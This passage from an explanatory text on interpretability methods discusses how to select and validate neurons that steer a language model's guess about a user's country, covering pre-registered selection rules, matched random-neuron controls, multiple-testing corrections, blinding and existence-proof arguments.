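A split does little good if the researcher keeps adjusting the method until the results on the test group look good. It helps to write the rule down before testing. For France, the rule might be to keep a neuron if clamping it alone at *f* = 0.5 raises the probability of "France" by at least 0.05 on the choosing prompts, to leave out the always-active neurons, and to test the remaining neurons together at *f* = 0.5. Fixing the strength in advance prevents the researcher from picking the best of nine after seeing all the results.

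A rule written in advance may turn out to be bad. Eftekharizadeh had named the model's written explanation as the main measure, but the edits were so small that the text hardly ever changed. In Qwen3-1.7B, 1,126 of 1,164 comparisons showed a difference of exactly zero. The protocol ruled out raising the edit strength until the text changed, because that would have meant searching over strengths, so the conclusions rest only on next-word predictions.

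Eftekharizadeh chose to edit the layer where a fitted direction best recovered the option the expert had named, without looking at the effects of any edit. This avoids double dipping, but in the models for which the study reports a layer, the chosen layer was 2 or 3, close to the input. The layer where information is easiest to read need not be the one where the model uses it. Choosing the layer with the largest steering effect might have found a better place to edit, but it would have favoured the tested direction over its controls. With enough prompts, a study could choose the layer by its steering effect on the prompts used for selection, choose each control's best layer in the same way, and compare the direction with its controls on the test prompts.

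Researchers who choose neurons by hand can go by written descriptions or by measured effects. Choosing by description, as with the 23 neurons in the Texas circuit, adds no selection bias from the steering results because it doesn't use them, but it can miss neurons that matter. Choosing by measured effect finds neurons that work, but the researcher then needs new prompts to measure how well they work.

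### Random neurons for comparison

Any strong enough push might change a model's answer, so researchers compare the chosen neurons with random ones. The random neurons should match the chosen ones on three properties:

- **Layer**, because neurons near the output affect the next word more directly.
- **Activation**, because a clamp set relative to each neuron's own range pushes harder on neurons with a wide range.
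- **Attribution score**, because some neurons matter for almost any output.

The size of the edit, which is the change in activation times the length of the neuron's output vector, is also worth checking. In Eftekharizadeh's one positive result, Llama 3.2 1B passed the study's criterion when the edit replaced the component. But in that test the real direction changed the stream about three times as much as one control and twelve times as much as the other, so the size of the edit could explain the larger effect.

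The comparison with random neurons has to use the test prompts. In the example with 200 useless candidates, random sets of 14 would average zero on the prompts used to choose the neurons, with a spread of 0.075. The chosen set's 0.53 would be seven spreads higher, so a set of useless neurons would look highly significant. Comparing with random neurons shows how much any disturbance of that size shifts the answer, but it doesn't correct for the advantage the chosen neurons gained from the search.

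Testing 100 random sets at nine strengths on 50 prompts takes only 45,000 forward passes, or under eight minutes at a hundred a second. Finding good matches for the chosen neurons is harder. If only a few other neurons in the circuit score as high, some of the "random" neurons may also be involved in the model's prediction of the country, and the comparison will then understate the chosen neurons' effect.

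*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turns this comparison into formal tests for whole circuits. One test draws 100 random circuits and counts how often the published circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better. The published circuit must do better in at least 96 of the 100 comparisons to support the claim, with 95% confidence, that it beats at least 90% of random circuits. The circuits for identifying indirect objects and for comparing years passed even against random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. Two circuits from very small models, one for repeating earlier text and one for completing code documentation, passed only against random circuits up to about 30% of the model's size.

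None of these four circuits passed all of the stricter tests, but two circuits known to be correct because someone had built them into the model did. One strict test checks whether any connection in the circuit is unnecessary by comparing the effect of removing it with the effect of removing connections added at random. Because a circuit has many connections, Shi and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of checks. They could remove about half the connections from the year-comparison circuit and a fifth from the indirect-object circuit without much loss.

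Shi and colleagues found that removing a published circuit did more damage than removing random connections from the rest of the model, in all four cases. But for the indirect-object and year-comparison circuits, removing every connection in the model did less damage than removing the circuit alone. This happened when they replaced the missing values with values from altered prompts, but not when they replaced them with zeros. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit.

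### Searching for something that is not there

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the fish's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to neural networks, describing a full analysis of a version of BERT, an older language model, with random weights. A simple classifier could still use the activations to predict better than chance whether a film review was positive. The analysis also found weak correlations, which a correction for multiple tests would remove, but some methods give results that are clearly better than chance and still no better than those from a random network.

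A copy of Llama with random weights could not fill in an infobox, so the country experiment needs a different control. One option is to assign each description a random target country and repeat the manual search, looking for 14 neurons that raise the probability of each description's own target. Because the targets are random, a set of neurons can succeed on new descriptions only by making Llama's guesses vaguer in general, so the control would also reveal that effect. If the search for France reaches a rise of 0.40 on the prompts used to choose the neurons and the search for random targets reaches 0.30, most of the France result may come from the searching.

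This check covers everything the researcher did, including unrecorded judgement calls. But it doubles the manual work, and it is fair only if the researcher searches as hard for the false target as for the real one. Few papers include anything like it. Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers and found no falsifiability tests, and only partial checks in three.

Arora and colleagues automated this check in their addition experiment by searching for remainders. The search found almost nothing except for 2 and 5, which divide 10, and those results came from two neurons. One promotes odd sums when its activation is positive. The other, in the final layer, lowers the output when the sum is not divisible by 5. The only strong result for 4 was the odd-sum neuron again.

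The check is convincing partly because it used all 10,000 sums. With that many, the chance spread of AUROC for a remainder after dividing by 3 is about 0.006, so chance alone should leave nearly every neuron within a few hundredths of 0.5. The values for 3, 7 and 9 ranged from 0.4 to 0.6, which is wider than chance would produce. Some neurons probably respond to particular sums, and those sums happen to favour certain remainders. So the false targets revealed a second source of error besides chance, but both were small compared with the scores for every last digit, which were at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. The check tests only how the labels picked out neurons, not whether steering the wrong neurons would have seemed to work or whether someone reading descriptions would have found a plausible explanation for them.

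Eftekharizadeh tested an intervention against two control directions. One was a random direction with the same overall pattern of variation as the model's activations. The other was fitted in the same way as the real direction, but after scrambling which option the expert had named. In Llama 3.2 3B, erasing the real direction scored 0.0028, the largest effect in the study. This was larger than the random direction's effect in all three repetitions, but the scrambled direction reproduced 61% to 76% of it, and the criterion allowed less than half. The edits were about the same size, so size doesn't explain the failure.

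The scrambling was not a perfect control, because it also changed which pairs of options appeared together in the fitting data. Still, a study that used only the random direction as a control would have reported a real effect. The other two main models also failed. Qwen3-1.7B showed no measurable effect, and the effect in Qwen3-8B was about 0.01% of the effect of changing the expert's option.

Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the study did not establish that explanations use the expert's claim. Explanations might still use it through another layer, several positions at once, or a form that a single direction cannot capture. The study also edited only one direction at one token, a much weaker intervention than clamping 14 neurons across a whole description, so its null result is little evidence about whether such a clamp would work.

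### Counting the attempts

Each additional set of neurons that a researcher tries on the test prompts is another chance to get a good result by luck. If someone tries 20 useless sets of 14 neurons and reports the best, the expected result is 1.9 standard deviations above zero, or about 0.14. Because the test prompts were used to choose the set, they no longer give an unbiased estimate of its effect.

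The code can log every run automatically, so readers can judge a result by how many attempts preceded it. Correcting for the number of attempts is harder. For the 200 candidates tested one at a time, a Bonferroni correction would require an effect of 3.5 standard errors, or 0.07. Neurons would then rarely pass by luck, but one with a real effect of 0.04 would pass only about 7% of the time. Correcting for every possible set is impractical, because 200 neurons can form about 10²¹ different sets of 14. No correction is needed if the researcher tests on a fresh group of prompts and uses it only once.

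The number of random sets should also be stated, because with *B* sets the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*B* + 1). Twenty sets are just enough to get below 0.05, and 100 can reach about 0.01.

### Blinding the chooser and adding a second one

People tend to find what they expect, especially when a neuron's description fits only loosely, as with the Houston neuron in the Texas circuit. To limit this, a colleague can mix candidates from the French circuit with candidates from another country's circuit, remove the labels, and ask the chooser to sort them. The person or model judging the steered answers also should not know which runs used the chosen neurons.

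Blinding takes little extra time, but it is only partly effective, because a neuron description that mentions French cuisine reveals the country. If the person choosing sees only code numbers and activations, they can't apply the human judgement that was the reason for searching by hand.

Having a second person choose from the same candidates mainly takes time, more than four hours for 257 candidates at a minute each. If two people each pick 14 of the 257 and share 7, they agree on 95% of the neurons, but only because both reject almost all of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is about 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

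Raters may agree less than people expect, even with written instructions. In Lin and Liu's audit, two people independently classified 30 papers with the same rubric. They agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper stated its assumptions (kappa 0.26) and 77% of the time on whether it included a falsifiability test (kappa 0.52).

Two people can also agree because they share the same mistaken expectation, so running both sets on the test prompts gives better evidence. If the sets differ and both work, this may be a case of what *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls overdetermination, where several separate mechanisms are each enough to produce a behaviour. The paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit. For the country experiment, that would mean reporting both sets and not claiming that either is *the* set of France neurons.

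### A hand-picked set as an existence proof

Someone who picks neurons by hand can reply that most of these precautions are unnecessary. One working set is enough to show that *some* small set of neurons can change Llama's guess about a user's country, however that set was found, just as a counterexample is valid no matter how many candidates were tried first.

This is a good reply. The shift on the tested prompts is a fact about the model, as it was in the example with 200 useless neurons, and it shows that some set of 14 neurons can produce that shift on those prompts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks for strict statistics elsewhere but exempts exploratory work that aims to generate hypotheses.

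Choi and colleagues could test their decoder with any neurons that changed Llama's guess. Even if the search had overstated how well the neurons work on other prompts, the comparison between the model and the decoder would still have been fair, because both were tested with the same clamp on the same prompts.

Finding a set of neurons that works proves only that it works on the prompts, settings and outputs the researcher tried. A set can work on 25 prompts and do nothing on the next 25, so a claim that it works on descriptions of Korean users in general needs testing on new descriptions. A claim that these neurons are special needs a comparison with random neurons, which might do as well, and no such comparison is reported for the country experiment. Making Llama write "France" in an infobox doesn't prove that any set can change its answers about currency or driving licences, which the researcher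 can test only with the indirect questions.

An existence proof also leaves open whether the model stores the belief in a few neurons. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and checking it against larger and smaller units. They cite a study of the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still read task information from the population of cells after excluding the individually selective ones. The necessity test does something similar for Llama. If the model still gives French answers for French users without the 14 neurons, the set can change the belief without being the only place where the model stores it.

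Finally, searching by hand can prove that neurons for steering a belief exist, but not that there are none. If a day of searching turns up no neurons that change Llama's guess about a user's religion, the right set may not have been on the list of candidates.
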